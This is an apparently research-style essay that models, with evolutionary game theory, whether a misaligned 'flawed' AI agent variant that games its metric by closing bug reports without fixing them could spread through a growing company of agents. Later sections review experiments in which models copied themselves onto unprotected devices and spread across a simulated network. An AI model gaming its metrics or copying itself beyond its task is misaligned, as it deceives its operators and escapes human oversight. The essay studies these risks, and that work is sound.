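For a company that stays at a hundred agents, the drift time τ reaches 1 after a hundred days. With γ = 0.5, τ reaches 1 after the 2,600 days calculated earlier. *The coalescent tree of a Markov branching process with generalised logistic growth* (2020) uses the same quantity to bound the remaining drift. In its model, the remaining variance is at most a constant times the expected total of 1/N over the remaining time.

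This clock is useful because any two family lines merge at rate 1 per unit of τ, however the size of the company changes.

Copying agents into new slots also causes some drift, which the clock leaves out. Including it would add at most about 1/N0 to τ over the whole course of growth, however fast, where N0 is the founding size. For a hundred founders, that is 0.01. This is negligible as long as replacement causes far more drift, which it doesn't under fast exponential growth.

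### Deriving the threshold

Under weak selection, the flawed share changes on average by (β/2)x(1 − x)Δ(x) per day, where β is the selection strength and Δ(x) the payoff difference. Growth doesn't change the average, because both types grow at the same rate per agent. As in *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games*, the fixation probability is the starting share x₀ plus all the expected changes added up. When selection is weak, we can calculate these changes as if the variant were neutral:

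φ ≈ x₀ + (β/2) ∫ E[x(1 − x)Δ(x)] dt

For the simplest coordination game, where Δ(x) = x − x*, this requires the neutral averages of x(1 − x) and x²(1 − x). The family-line argument used earlier for a population of constant size gives both.

For x(1 − x), the lines of two random agents must still be separate when traced back to the founders, which has a chance of e^(−τ), and the first must lead to the flawed founder, which has a chance of x₀. If the variant starts out rare, this gives

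E[x(1 − x)] = x₀ e^(−τ)

For x²(1 − x), exactly one merger must have happened among three lines. The first merger happens at rate 3 and the next at rate 1, so the chance that exactly two lines remain at time τ is (3/2)(e^(−τ) − e^(−3τ)). One time in three, the merged pair is the right one, which gives

E[x²(1 − x)] = (x₀/2)(e^(−τ) − e^(−3τ))

Each unit of drift time lasts N(τ) days, and selection acts on every one of those days. We therefore have to weight both averages by N(τ). With the shorthand

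L(s) = ∫₀^∞ N(τ) e^(−sτ) dτ

the fixation probability becomes

φ ≈ x₀ + (βx₀/2) [½(L(1) − L(3)) − x*L(1)]

Weak selection favors the variant if the bracket is positive, which means

x* < ½ (1 − L(3)/L(1))

If N is constant, L(s) is N/s, the ratio L(3)/L(1) is 1/3, and the threshold is again one third.

The second average divided by the first is ½(1 − e^(−2τ)). This is the average flawed share at drift time τ, with each possible outcome weighted by how often flawed and honest agents compete for slots in it. It starts near zero, when there is only one flawed agent, and rises towards one half. The threshold is the average of this share over all the contests in an invasion attempt. In a growing company, more of the contests happen late, when the flawed share is higher in the attempts that are still undecided. Growth therefore always raises the threshold above one third, but never above one half,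 and shrinking lowers it.

The derivation assumes that the founding population is large, the variant starts out rare, payoffs change linearly with the variant's share, agents are copied one at a time, and the company's growth doesn't depend on how many agents are flawed. Drift must also be able to bring every attempt to either fixation or extinction. Selection has to stay weak until drift has done this for nearly all attempts, which is the hardest condition to meet in a growing company.

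### Linear and power-law growth

Suppose that the company adds a slots per day, whatever its size. On the drift clock this is exponential growth, N(τ) = N0 e^(aτ), so L(s) = N0/(s − a). For a below 1, the threshold is

x* < 1/(3 − a)

Even very slow growth raises the threshold above one third. A company that starts with a hundred agents and adds one slot every two days takes 200 days to double, and its threshold is 0.4. The tipping share in the coding company with spot checks is also exactly 0.4, so this rate of growth would cancel the effect of weak selection on the flaw's chances. If the company instead removed one random agent per day, a would be −1 and the threshold would fall to 1/4.

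When a is 1 or more, L(1) is infinite. The population then grows large enough for selection to overpower drift while some attempts are still undecided, however weak selection is. By then, drift has spread the undecided attempts evenly over all shares between 0 and 1. Selection therefore helps the variant if the tipping share is below one half, so one half is the threshold.

For the growth law of Ashcroft and colleagues, N(t) = N0 t^γ, the drift clock gives

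N(τ) = N0 [1 + (1 − γ)N0 τ]^(γ/(1 − γ))

for γ below 1. If N0 is large, the 1 in the bracket hardly matters, and the threshold simplifies to

x* < ½ (1 − 3^(−1/(1 − γ)))

| Growth exponent γ | Threshold for large N0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.384 |
| 0.5 | 0.444 |
| 0.75 | 0.494 |

The simulations that tested the one-third law used γ = 0.5 and a hundred founders, so N(τ) = 100(1 + 50τ). This gives L(1) = 5,100, L(3) = 589 and a threshold of 0.442. The tipping shares that Ashcroft and colleagues examined most closely, up to 0.407, are all below this threshold. The formula therefore predicts that the chance of takeover at first rises with β, which agrees with the direction they reported.

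However, the simulations don't test the exact number. The formula describes only the initial slope, and the rise is tiny where the formula is accurate. For a tipping share of 0.407 and β = 0.0001, it predicts an increase of 0.009 percentage points, about half the margin of error with a million runs.

### The coding company as it grows

In the coding company, payoff differences are a fifth as large as in the simulations, so the effect of selection is too. With a hundred founders, selection changes a lone flawed agent's 1 percent chance of takeover by the following amounts:

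| | Constant size | Growth with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| With spot checks (x* = 0.4) | −0.0067β | +0.22β |
| Without spot checks (x* = 0.25) | +0.0083β | +0.98β |

With spot checks, growth reverses the sign of the effect, because 0.4 lies between one third and the new threshold. Growth also makes the effect much larger in both versions, because an invasion attempt lasts far longer when drift is weak, which gives selection more days to act.

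But these figures hold only for extremely weak selection. Drift decides most attempts by about τ = 1, when the company has 5,100 agents. At that size, selection is weak only if β is far below 0.002. With spot checks and β = 0.0005, growth raises the flaw's chance of taking over from 1 percent to about 1.01 percent.

*The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) explains why this condition matters by showing that fixation probabilities and criteria for success depend on whether a calculation lets selection become weak before or after the population becomes large. The one-third law needs selection to become weak first. A company that grows without limit has a fixed β and an ever larger N, so it always ends up in the opposite regime. The new threshold applies only if drift has almost entirely decided which variant takes over before then.

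At β = 0.1, the longer climb to the tipping share hurts the flaw, as it did in the simulations. With spot checks, a rare flawed line shrinks by about 0.4 percent per day relative to the honest agents. The climb to a 40 percent share takes about 47 days at constant population size but about 600 days with γ = 0.5. If the handicap stayed at full strength for those 600 days, it would shrink the line about tenfold, but it weakens as the line approaches its tipping share.

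Growth protects lines past the tipping share, but this protection outweighs the handicap only when selection is very weak. This fits another simulation result, that raising β moved the most favorable growth exponent towards zero. When selection was too strong, any growth reduced the variant's chances.

*Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) analyzes the extreme case for populations of constant size. In that case, a lone variant below its tipping point has no chance of taking over.

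### Exponential growth without a limit

If the company grows exponentially at a daily rate g, all future replacements together cause only as much drift as 1/g days of replacements at the founding size. At 10 percent growth per day, that is ten days' worth. Copying agents into new slots adds one more day's worth. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019), a review, describes drift weakening in the same way in bacteria, and *Stochastic clonal dynamics and genetic turnover in exponentially growing populations* (2021) notes that drift sometimes causes only small fluctuations in a line's share.

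The threshold formula doesn't work here, because the company becomes infinitely large at a finite drift time and both L(1) and L(3) are infinite. If selection is slight, drift first moves the flawed share to a random value and then stops. Selection then acts for an unlimited time, moving the share towards 100 percent if that value is above the tipping share and towards zero if it is below.

Any amount of selection therefore has a large effect in the end, because almost every company ends up nearly all flawed or nearly all honest. Without selection, the flawed share would stay where drift had left it, averaging 1/N0 across many companies. Selection favors the flaw if the chance of ending above the tipping share is greater than 1/N0.

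That chance depends on how fast the company grows compared with how often its agents replace each other. For a hundred founders, one of them flawed, and selection too slight to matter until the share has settled, it is roughly as follows:

| Growth per day | Threshold for x* | Flaw prevails without spot checks (x* = 0.25) | Flaw prevails with spot checks (x* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
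| 2% | 0.35 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Far faster than replacement | 0.045 | less than 1 in a trillion | practically zero |

Slow exponential growth raises the threshold above one third, as power-law growth does. Fast growth lowers it far below one third, because drift stops before a single flawed agent's descendants can reach a large share of the population. At 1 percent growth, the company will undergo as much drift in total as it would in a hundred days at its founding size, enough for some flawed agents' descendants to exceed 25 or even 40 percent of the population.

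The last row has an exact solution. If growth far outpaces replacement, the company behaves like the urn to which somebody keeps adding marbles of the colors drawn. *Metabolic Variability in Micro-Populations* uses this urn to calculate how many cells of each type a small colony contains after a given number of divisions. When one founder is flawed and the number of copies is very large, the flawed share settles according to what statisticians call a Beta(1, N0 − 1) distribution. The chance that it ends above x* is

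(1 − x*)^(N0 − 1)

Setting this equal to 1/N0 gives the threshold:

| Founding size N0 | Neutral benchmark | Threshold for x* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.23 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.045 |

The danger is therefore concentrated in very small pilots. Suppose a company starts with four coding agents, one of them flawed, and expands rapidly. Without spot checks, the flawed agent starts at its tipping share of 0.25, and the flaw prevails with a probability of 42 percent. With spot checks, the probability is 22 percent, slightly below the benchmark of 25 percent. If the pilot starts with ten agents, one of them flawed, the probability is 7.5 percent without spot checks and 1 percent with them, and the benchmark is 10 percent.

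"Prevails" here means that the flawed share approaches 100 percent. This differs from fixation because some honest agents may always remain. *Generalized Urn Models of Evolutionary Processes* treats success the same way for growing populations under selection. It proves that if a growing population can reach the neighborhood of a stable mix, it converges to that mix with positive probability. In a coordination game, the two stable mixes are a population of only flawed agents and a population of only honest agents.

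### Growth that stops at a ceiling

A real company stops growing when it runs out of hardware or demand. If it grows from N0 agents to a ceiling of K, almost all the drift may happen after it reaches the ceiling. Wienand and colleagues describe how slow drift towards fixation resumes in bacteria once a population stops growing.

If the company reaches the ceiling before replacements have caused much drift, we can ignore the growth phase and treat the company as if it had always had K agents. *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* makes this substitution for populations that settle quickly at their maximum size. Czuppon and Traulsen tested a similar substitution by simulating a coordination game that starts with 20 individuals in a population that settles at about 50. A formula that assumes a nearly constant size predicted the fixation probability almost as well as their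 own formula, which accounts for the changing size.

The threshold then returns to about one third. It is slightly higher because the random copying during growth has already spread the flawed share a little. If growth is much faster than replacement, adding this effect gives

x* < (N0 + 4) / (3(N0 + 2))

For a hundred founders the threshold is 0.34, and for ten it is 0.39.

The threshold is higher if the company waits before expanding. Suppose it stays at N0 agents until drift time τ₁ and then jumps to a much larger size. The general formula gives

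x* < ½ (1 − e^(−2τ₁)/3)

If a company runs a pilot of a hundred agents for ten days before the jump, the threshold is 0.36. It rises to 0.44 for a fifty-day pilot and 0.48 for a hundred-day pilot. A longer pilot gives drift more time to increase a flawed line's share before the expansion weakens drift. Weak selection would therefore work against a flaw with a tipping share of 0.4 if the company expanded immediately, but favor it if the company expanded after fifty days.

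All these thresholds also require weak selection, and what counts as weak now depends on the ceiling. An immediate expansion multiplies the effect of selection by about K/N0. If the coding company with spot checks grows from 100 to 10,000 agents, the effect on the flaw's chance of takeover changes from −0.0067β to about −0.6β, and the formula is accurate only if β is far below 0.001. As at constant size, selection strength times population size must be small. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* meets this condition by letting the product approach zero. Traulsen and colleagues find that no universal rule like the one-third law exists if the product instead stays fixed in ever larger populations.

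At β = 0.1, selection is too strong for the formula at a large ceiling, but we can combine the urn with the constant-size formula. The urn gives the flawed share when the company reaches the ceiling, and the constant-size formula gives the chance of fixation from there. If a company of a hundred agents with one flawed agent expands almost instantly, the flaw's chance of takeover is:

| Size after expansion | Without spot checks (x* = 0.25) | With spot checks (x* = 0.4) |
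|---|---|---|
| 100 (no expansion) | 1.07% | 0.93% |
| 1,000 | 1.16% | 0.41% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | about 1 in 40 million |

Growth has stopped, so these are chances of fixation in the strict sense. Without spot checks, expanding to a thousand agents slightly raises the flaw's chance, but expanding to ten thousand cuts it to about a fiftieth of the neutral benchmark, because drift is then too weak to carry the flaw to its tipping share.

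A flaw still has a better chance of taking over if it appears before the expansion. Without spot checks, a flaw that appears in one agent once the company has ten thousand has a 1 in 920,000 chance of taking over. A flaw that appears in one of the hundred founders has a chance of about 1 in 5,000, because the expansion copies it too, leaving it in a hundred agents on average instead of one.

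## What if growth depends on how the agents behave?

In the calculations so far, the company's growth is imposed from outside, as it is in the simulations by Ashcroft and colleagues. But the agents' behavior may affect how many of them the company can afford. Suppose customers pay only for bugs that are actually fixed, and the company spends the revenue on slots. An honest agent then helps pay for slots that any agent's copy can fill. A flawed agent closes more reports, so the scheduler copies it more often, but it brings in less money. A company of honest agents can afford 200 slots, and a company of flawed ones only 100, so as the flaw spreads, its share of the slots grows while the total number shrinks.

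Biologists study the same conflict in bacteria. Some cells release molecules that help every cell nearby take up iron, while others save the resources needed to make these molecules and use their neighbors'. The producers are *cooperators*, like the honest agents here, and the others are *free riders*, like the flawed ones.

### Losing in every team but gaining overall

Suppose the company has two teams, each paying for its own slots. One starts with three honest agents and one flawed agent, the other with one honest agent and three flawed ones. The first team earns well and grows to 40 agents, 28 of them honest. The second grows to 10 agents, 2 of them honest. The honest share has fallen within each team, from 75 to 70 percent in the first and from 25 to 20 percent in the second, but it has risen from 50 to 60 percent across the company because the more honest team grew more. Statisticians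 call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2010), in *Evolutionary game theory in growing populations*, show that chance alone can produce such a rise, even if all populations start with the same mix. In their model, both types reproduce at a rate proportional to 1 + ph, where h is the share of cooperators and p is how strongly they boost growth. Free riders also have an advantage, s, over cooperators in the same population. Both types' death rate rises with population size, so a population of only free riders levels off at about K individuals and one of only cooperators at about K(1 + p).

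Melbinger and colleagues simulated 10,000 populations with s = 0.05 and p = 10, each starting with two cooperators and two free riders. The share of cooperators among all individuals in all populations rose at first and fell only later, whereas without chance it would have fallen from the start. In a population of four, one extra cooperator raises the share from 50 to 60 percent. That population then grows faster, and its higher share of cooperators lasts because drift weakens as the population grows. Populations with an extra free rider grow more slowly and make up less of the total.

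A short calculation shows when this effect is strong enough. Differences in growth raise the overall share of cooperators at a rate of p times the variance of h across populations. Selection within populations lowers it at a rate of s(1 + ph)h(1 − h). Random copying during growth from N0 founders produces a variance of about h(1 − h)/N0. The overall share can therefore rise if

sN0 < p/(1 + ph₀)

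where h₀ is the starting share of cooperators. Melbinger and colleagues reach the same condition by a more elaborate method, as an approximation for large N0. With their values, the founding population must be smaller than about 33. Cremer, Melbinger and Frey (2011), in *Evolutionary and Population Dynamics*, have 2N0 in place of N0, which lowers the limit to about 17. In the coding company, honesty only doubles the number of slots, so p is 1. If flawed agents have a 5 percent advantage and teams start half honest, the 2010 condition requires fewer than about 13 founders per team.

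This rise appears only when all the populations are counted together. In any single population, the expected share of cooperators falls from the beginning, because reproduction favors free riders and deaths favor neither type. The rise therefore doesn't protect a company with one team and one budget.

The rise is also usually temporary. Once the populations fill up, the more cooperative ones stop outgrowing the others, but selection within each population continues. With K = 100, a half-cooperative population at first grows towards about 600 individuals. If free riders take over, it shrinks back to about 100. In the 2011 paper, the rise can become permanent if cells go dormant instead of dying and being replaced, because selection then stops when growth does. The equivalent for the coding company would be to stop replacing agents once all slots are full.

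### Dissolving and refounding teams

Cooperators can also keep their gains if groups repeatedly break up and re-form. *Growth dynamics and the evolution of cooperation in microbial populations* (Cremer, Melbinger and Frey, 2012) simulates thousands of groups that grow separately, merge into one pool, then split at random into new small groups. Free riders have a 10 percent advantage within each group, and a group of cooperators can grow eleven times as large as a group of free riders.

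The number of founders matters even before the first merger. With an average of 30 founders per group, the overall share of cooperators fell immediately. With an average of six, it rose at first but later dropped below its starting level. With an average of four, it stayed above that level because many groups happened to have only cooperators, and these groups grew very large.

After many rounds of merging and splitting, the outcome also depended on how long the groups grew before each merger. The unit of time here is roughly how long a small group of free riders takes to grow 2.7-fold:

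| Average founders per group | Time between mergers | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | Both types coexist, whatever the starting mix |
| 5 | 20 | Cooperators take over if they start at 60 percent and die out if they start at 50 percent |

When mergers are frequent, groups return to the pool while they are still growing. Faster growth helps cooperators most when they are rare, and free riders gain when cooperators are common. A flaw that appeared in one honest agent could therefore spread, but not take over. When mergers are rare, most groups end up with only one type. If most agents are honest at the start, there are enough large, all-honest groups to eliminate the flaw. In simulations using conditions from a real experiment, cooperators took over when there were three or fewer founders.

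In that experiment, Chuang and colleagues (2009) grew two strains of *E. coli* together in small wells. One strain made a substance that protected both from an antibiotic. They repeatedly mixed the wells and started new cultures. The protective strain's share of the total population increased even though the other strain grew faster in every well. The simulations matched these results closely without any parameters fitted to them. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* also reports experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* that qualitatively confirm the temporary rise of cooperation.

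A single cooperator can also start this process in a population of free riders. According to *The Emergence of Cooperation from a Single Mutant during Microbial Life-Cycles* (2015), the more cooperative groups grow faster as long as groups differ, even if none consists entirely of cooperators.

Small founding groups can therefore protect honest agents when many separately funded teams compete, because the teams in which the flaw took over earn less. Restarting a single company from a few survivors lacks this protection and could push a flaw past its tipping share.

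### Payoffs that decide who dies

In *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations*, Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015) model a population whose size depends on the game's payoffs. Individuals reproduce and die at constant rates, and they also die in competition, at a rate inversely proportional to their payoff against the rival they meet. A population of one type therefore levels off at a size proportional to that type's payoff against itself. If payoffs instead raised birth rates, such a population would either die out or grow without limit.

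A variant can take over in this model and leave everyone worse off. Suppose flawed agents outperform honest ones in every mix, but earn only a quarter as much among themselves as honest agents do among themselves. If the flawed agents take over, the population shrinks to a quarter of its former size. Every population in this model eventually dies out by chance, but the expected time until that happens rises rapidly with population size, so smaller populations tend to die out sooner.

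In other games, the damage keeps the variant rare. Huang and colleagues analyze the snowdrift game, a coexistence game in which two players can share a task that benefits both. A player who shirks while the other works still gets the benefit, but two shirkers get almost nothing. In their example, a population of only workers would number about 1,000. After shirkers invade, the population settles at about 964 workers and 18 shirkers, which is less than 2 percent shirkers. With the same payoffs, the standard equation for an infinite population, in which only shares matter, gives 53 percent shirkers.

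The difference arises because competition between two shirkers is twenty times as deadly as competition between two workers. Shirkers do well while they mostly meet workers, but they start killing each other long before they are common. Once only about 18 shirkers are left, random fluctuations are likely to eliminate them, and the population then returns to about 1,000 workers.

Czuppon and Traulsen used this model to derive their weak-selection condition, b > d, for tipping shares near one half. Unlike the constant-size condition, a + 2b > c + 2d, it omits a and c, the payoffs each type gets from meeting a variant.

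A calculation that is not from their paper suggests that the one-third law still holds in this model for lower tipping shares. If all payoffs are close to 1 and a large population is near its equilibrium size, the variant's death rate is lower than the resident's by an amount proportional to the variant's payoff advantage Δ(x), where x is the variant's share. To first order, we can calculate population size and drift as if the two types were identical, so random changes in size favor neither type. The expected changes in the variant's share therefore add up as they do at constant size, and the threshold is again one third. If the variant appears while the population is still growing, the threshold is higher, as it is with imposed growth.

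Death rates depend on inverse payoffs, so a payoff slightly below 1 raises the death rate by more than a payoff equally far above 1 lowers it. This asymmetry matters when payoffs differ more. In the coding company, it raises the tipping share from 0.40 to about 0.45 with spot checks and from 0.25 to about 0.29 without them.

### Why larger populations are harder to invade

*Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (Constable, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) shows that cooperators can benefit from living in larger populations even if they reproduce more slowly. In its model, cooperators release a substance that speeds up everyone's reproduction, but their own baseline reproduction rate is lower by a fraction ε. Free riders would always win in an infinite population.

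Suppose first that cooperating puts an agent at no disadvantage. A newcomer's chance of taking over is then the neutral benchmark, which is 0.5 percent for one flawed agent among 200 honest ones and 1 percent for one honest agent among 100 flawed ones. The honest agent is twice as likely to take over because it has half as many residents to replace.

A small cost does not cancel this advantage. Written in terms of the two population sizes, the condition that Constable and colleagues derive for honest agents to remain the better invaders is

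ε < ln(N_honest/N_flawed) / N_flawed

For companies of 200 and 100 agents, the cost must be below 0.69 percent. For 20,000 and 10,000 agents, it must be below 0.007 percent, because drift is much weaker there. At a cost of 0.5 percent, their equations give the following chances of takeover:

| | Chance of takeover | Neutral benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One flawed agent among honest ones | 0.64% | 0.5% |
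| One honest agent among flawed ones | 0.77% | 1% |

"Reversal" in this result refers to a comparison between the two invasions. The flawed agent's chance of taking over is still above its neutral benchmark, and the honest agent's is still below its own. If a company started with equal numbers of both types, the flawed type would be more likely to take over, regardless of how it affected the company's size.

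The reversal also depends on where new variants come from. Constable and colleagues point out that larger populations are harder to invade but produce more mutants. If every agent has the same small chance of gaining or losing the flaw, an honest company of 200 produces twice as many invaders as a flawed company of 100. When honesty carries no disadvantage, these extra invaders exactly cancel the honest company's advantage. When honesty carries a 0.5 percent disadvantage, honest companies turn flawed about 1.6 times as often as flawed companies turn honest. The larger size protects honest companies only if the rate at which invaders arrive doesn't increase with the number of agents, for instance if they come from an occasional faulty update to one agent.

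Splitting the agents into separate teams strengthens the effect. If teams occasionally exchange agents, larger, more honest teams are harder to invade and also send out more agents. With very many teams and very little exchange, the largest disadvantage at which honest agents can still prevail doubles, to 1.4 percent if an all-honest team has 200 agents and an all-misaligned team has 100. This limit depends on the size of each team, so it holds however large the whole company is. Constable and colleagues simulated a grid of 10,000 patches, each equivalent to a team, in which cooperators had a 2 percent disadvantage. The share of cooperators rose, whereas it fell to zero in the same model without randomness.

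They compare this with an earlier experiment on yeast, in which some cells make an enzyme that releases sugar for their neighbors. Free riders that started at 1 percent of the yeast on a plate were undetectable after about 800 generations. This protection against free riders fails if individuals or the shared substance move too freely between patches. A common budget would also remove it in the coding company, because flawed teams would then be funded by the revenue of honest ones.

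### A flaw that damages its own resource

In a company with one budget, a flaw can spread even if it reduces revenue, because lost slots hurt honest and flawed agents alike and the scheduler still copies flawed ones at a higher rate. If flawed agents have a 5 percent advantage in baseline copying rate, the model of Constable and colleagues gives a single flawed agent among 200 honest ones a 2.5 percent chance of taking over, five times the neutral benchmark. If it does take over, the company shrinks to 100 agents. If flawed agents can't earn enough to pay for even a few slots, their takeover destroys the company and the flaw with it. Huang and colleagues mention this possibility as "evolutionary suicide".

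Yeast experiments show that such a takeover is not inevitable. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, conclude that feedback between the mix of types and population size can decide whether a species that relies on cooperation survives. In *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on experiments with cooperating and cheating yeast, Allen and Nowak (2013) stress that the outcome depends on the initial mix of strains. A collapse can even help cooperators recover, according to *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (2017). This could happen, for example, if the few survivors start small, separate groups, some without free riders.

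The flaw is most likely to lose if it mainly harms the agents that have it, as it does in small teams with separate budgets. But an expanding company could easily mistake a temporary rise in its overall share of honest agents for a lasting one. That share may rise for months while the share in every mixed team falls, and it may start to fall only after the teams stop growing. To see the problem earlier, the company would have to track the share within each team.

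All these protections also require revenue to depend on the bugs that agents actually fix. If customers pay for closed reports instead, flawed agents may bring in more money than honest ones. In the earlier example with spot checks, a company of flawed agents closes 12 percent more reports than a company of honest ones, so it could afford more slots. Teams of flawed agents would then have the advantages that these models give to cooperators, outgrowing honest teams and being harder to invade.

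## Do AI agents copy, vary and compete in the way the models need?

The formulas require that agents be copied with their flaws intact and compete for slots, and the scheduler in the coding company ensures both. Real AI agents meet these conditions only partly, and the evidence comes from separate experiments on copying, selection and growth.

An agent can copy itself, or a person or a scheduling program can copy it. The formulas apply either way, because they contain only the rates at which each type gains and loses slots. But who makes the copies affects how fast they appear, what they inherit and whether anyone can stop them.

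### Agents that copy themselves

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for skills they would need to copy themselves, such as obtaining computing power and installing a copy on it. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent on eleven such tasks. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 percent. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble installing copies and keeping them running.

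These tasks are simplified, and a model would have to complete several in a row without being caught to copy itself in the real world. With an independent 60 percent chance at each of four stages, for example, it would succeed 13 percent of the time. AISI also points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in practice or would try to without being told. The institute found only limited evidence of models copying themselves unprompted outside controlled environments.

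More recent models can complete the whole sequence in a simplified test. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could copy itself from start to finish, as could stronger models. It reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Models small enough for cheap hardware managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and think a population of such copies might double within days.

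Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that the target machines in the test required no authentication, which makes the results an upper bound. He also quotes Anthropic's caveat, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Nolan reports an objection from Gregory Kurtzer, the head of a software company, that the researchers launched the agents with their own software and instructed them to spread. The experiment therefore measures what models can do on unprotected machines when instructed, but not how often an agent with some other task would start copying itself.

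A copy also doesn't have to resemble the agent that made it. In Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working model on another machine in 81 percent of its attempts, but that model was Qwen, which is smaller and freely available. One version of Qwen, copying itself, succeeded in only 33 percent of attempts, so the second generation would be worse at copying than the first. Each copy received the original agent's prompt and supporting software, so a flaw in the prompt would pass to the next generation even though the original agent's skill at copying would not.

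Later generations can also get better at copying. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for the copies that came after them, success at setting up a model on a device rose from 45 percent in the first generation to up to 84 percent in later ones. An increase of this size can determine whether a line survives. If setup is the only obstacle and each copy gets two attempts before somebody wipes its device, a 45 percent success rate gives each copy 0.9 successors on average, so every line eventually dies out. At 84 percent, the average is about 1.7, and a line that starts with one copy has a 96 percent chance of surviving until devices run out.

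Size limits which models can spread by copying themselves. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would attract attention, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present. The largest models run in data centers, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down.

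A population of small self-copying agents would also grow differently from the coding company. As long as unprotected devices remain, nearly every copy makes the population larger. A population that doubles every three days grows by 26 percent a day. A flaw in one of its first hundred copies would on average stay at 1 percent of the population, like the red marble in the urn, unless it also made copying faster or slower.

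### Agents that people copy

In ordinary deployment, a person or a program starts another copy from the same files. The copy is identical to the original unless somebody edits it, so agents inherit traits more faithfully than any organism does. Variation comes from changes to prompts, tools and model versions. People select among the resulting setups by keeping those that do well and dropping the others.

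Whether a flaw spreads depends on what people copy as well as how often they copy. If the coding company started every new agent from an approved master file, the flawed agent would leave no descendants, however many reports it closed. The flaw spreads only if the company copies running agents, or if somebody notices that one agent closes unusually many reports and gives its instructions to others. Pilgrim and colleagues designed their simulated market to represent this second practice, in which owners try different prompts, discontinue the agents that perform poorly and copy the ones that perform well.

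### Selection among twenty agents

Besides the token-priced market and the neutral version described at the start, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market that charged for mistakes. In both markets, an agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer. The accuracy market fined it 500 for a wrong one, while the token market charged one unit per token written. Newcomers' prompts came from the five most profitable survivors. All agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the table averages ten runs of each version:

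| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lines left out of 20 | Final share of the largest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The agents got no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have learned what worked. Only the mix of prompts changed. In the token market, the surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

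Accuracy fell because models that write less also calculate less reliably. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was almost as high in the neutral control. The link therefore comes from the language model itself, and selection for short answers also favored wrong ones. A misaligned variant could spread in the same way if its misalignment came with a trait that people reward.

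In the neutral control, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent without any selection. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out that the rewording itself favored more careful prompts. Rewording may therefore explain some of the improvement in the accuracy market, but it can't explain the collapse in the token market, which went in the opposite direction.

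The token market also got further towards a takeover, though both markets changed behavior a great deal. In the accuracy market, an agent had to get 80 percent of its answers right to break even. Once most agents did, few went bankrupt, so there were only about 19 replacements per run and several founding lines survived. In the token market, an agent had to write fewer than 100 tokens to break even, and the average was still 160 in the last round. Bankruptcies therefore continued, with about 48 replacements per run, and in eight of the ten runs only one founding line was left.

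This is close to a fixation experiment. The population stayed at twenty, and Pilgrim and colleagues traced every agent back to its founder. In the neutral control, an average of 6.7 founding lines remained after 48 random replacements, close to the Moran process's prediction of about six.

The same theory explains why none of the neutral runs ended with a single line. In a population of twenty, a neutral takeover takes 380 replacements on average, eight times as many as a run had. Eight takeovers with selection and none in the neutral runs therefore show that selection made takeover much faster, but not how likely any particular prompt was to win. Part of the speed may come from drawing all parents from five agents, since the neutral control drew them from the whole population. That would concentrate descent in fewer lines, but it would not make accuracy fall in run after run.

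An experimenter could measure a fixation probability by starting with nineteen copies of one prompt and one copy of another, then letting them copy and compete without rewording until only one prompt was left. If neither prompt had an advantage, the single copy would take over in 5 percent of runs, which is the neutral benchmark. Distinguishing a 10 percent chance of takeover from that benchmark would require almost two hundred runs.

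Even then, the experiment would test only the simplest kind of variant. The agents didn't trade, communicate or review each other's answers, so what an agent earned didn't depend on which other agents were present. A flaw in this market therefore has no tipping share, and the one-third law doesn't apply to it.

### Selection when agents affect each other

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population in which payoffs do depend on the mix of strategies. Three language models wrote strategies for games in which an individual's interest conflicts with the group's, then turned them into code. Half of the prompts were for a strategy that served the group and half for one that served the agent itself. In one of these games, the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit of money or puts it into a fund, which is doubled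 and divided equally among all players.

The population consists of 512 simulated users, each with an AI assistant that combines one of the three models with one of the two attitudes. After every set of games, each user looks at one other user's payoff and may switch to that user's combination. The chance of switching follows the Fermi rule, which Ashcroft and colleagues also use for replacement. Users occasionally change model or attitude at random. The users do the copying, and the population size is constant.

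Willis and colleagues ran each simulation for 2,000 generations and averaged the last hundred generations over a hundred runs. In the table, 0 percent welfare is the worst total payoff possible in each game and 100 percent is the best.

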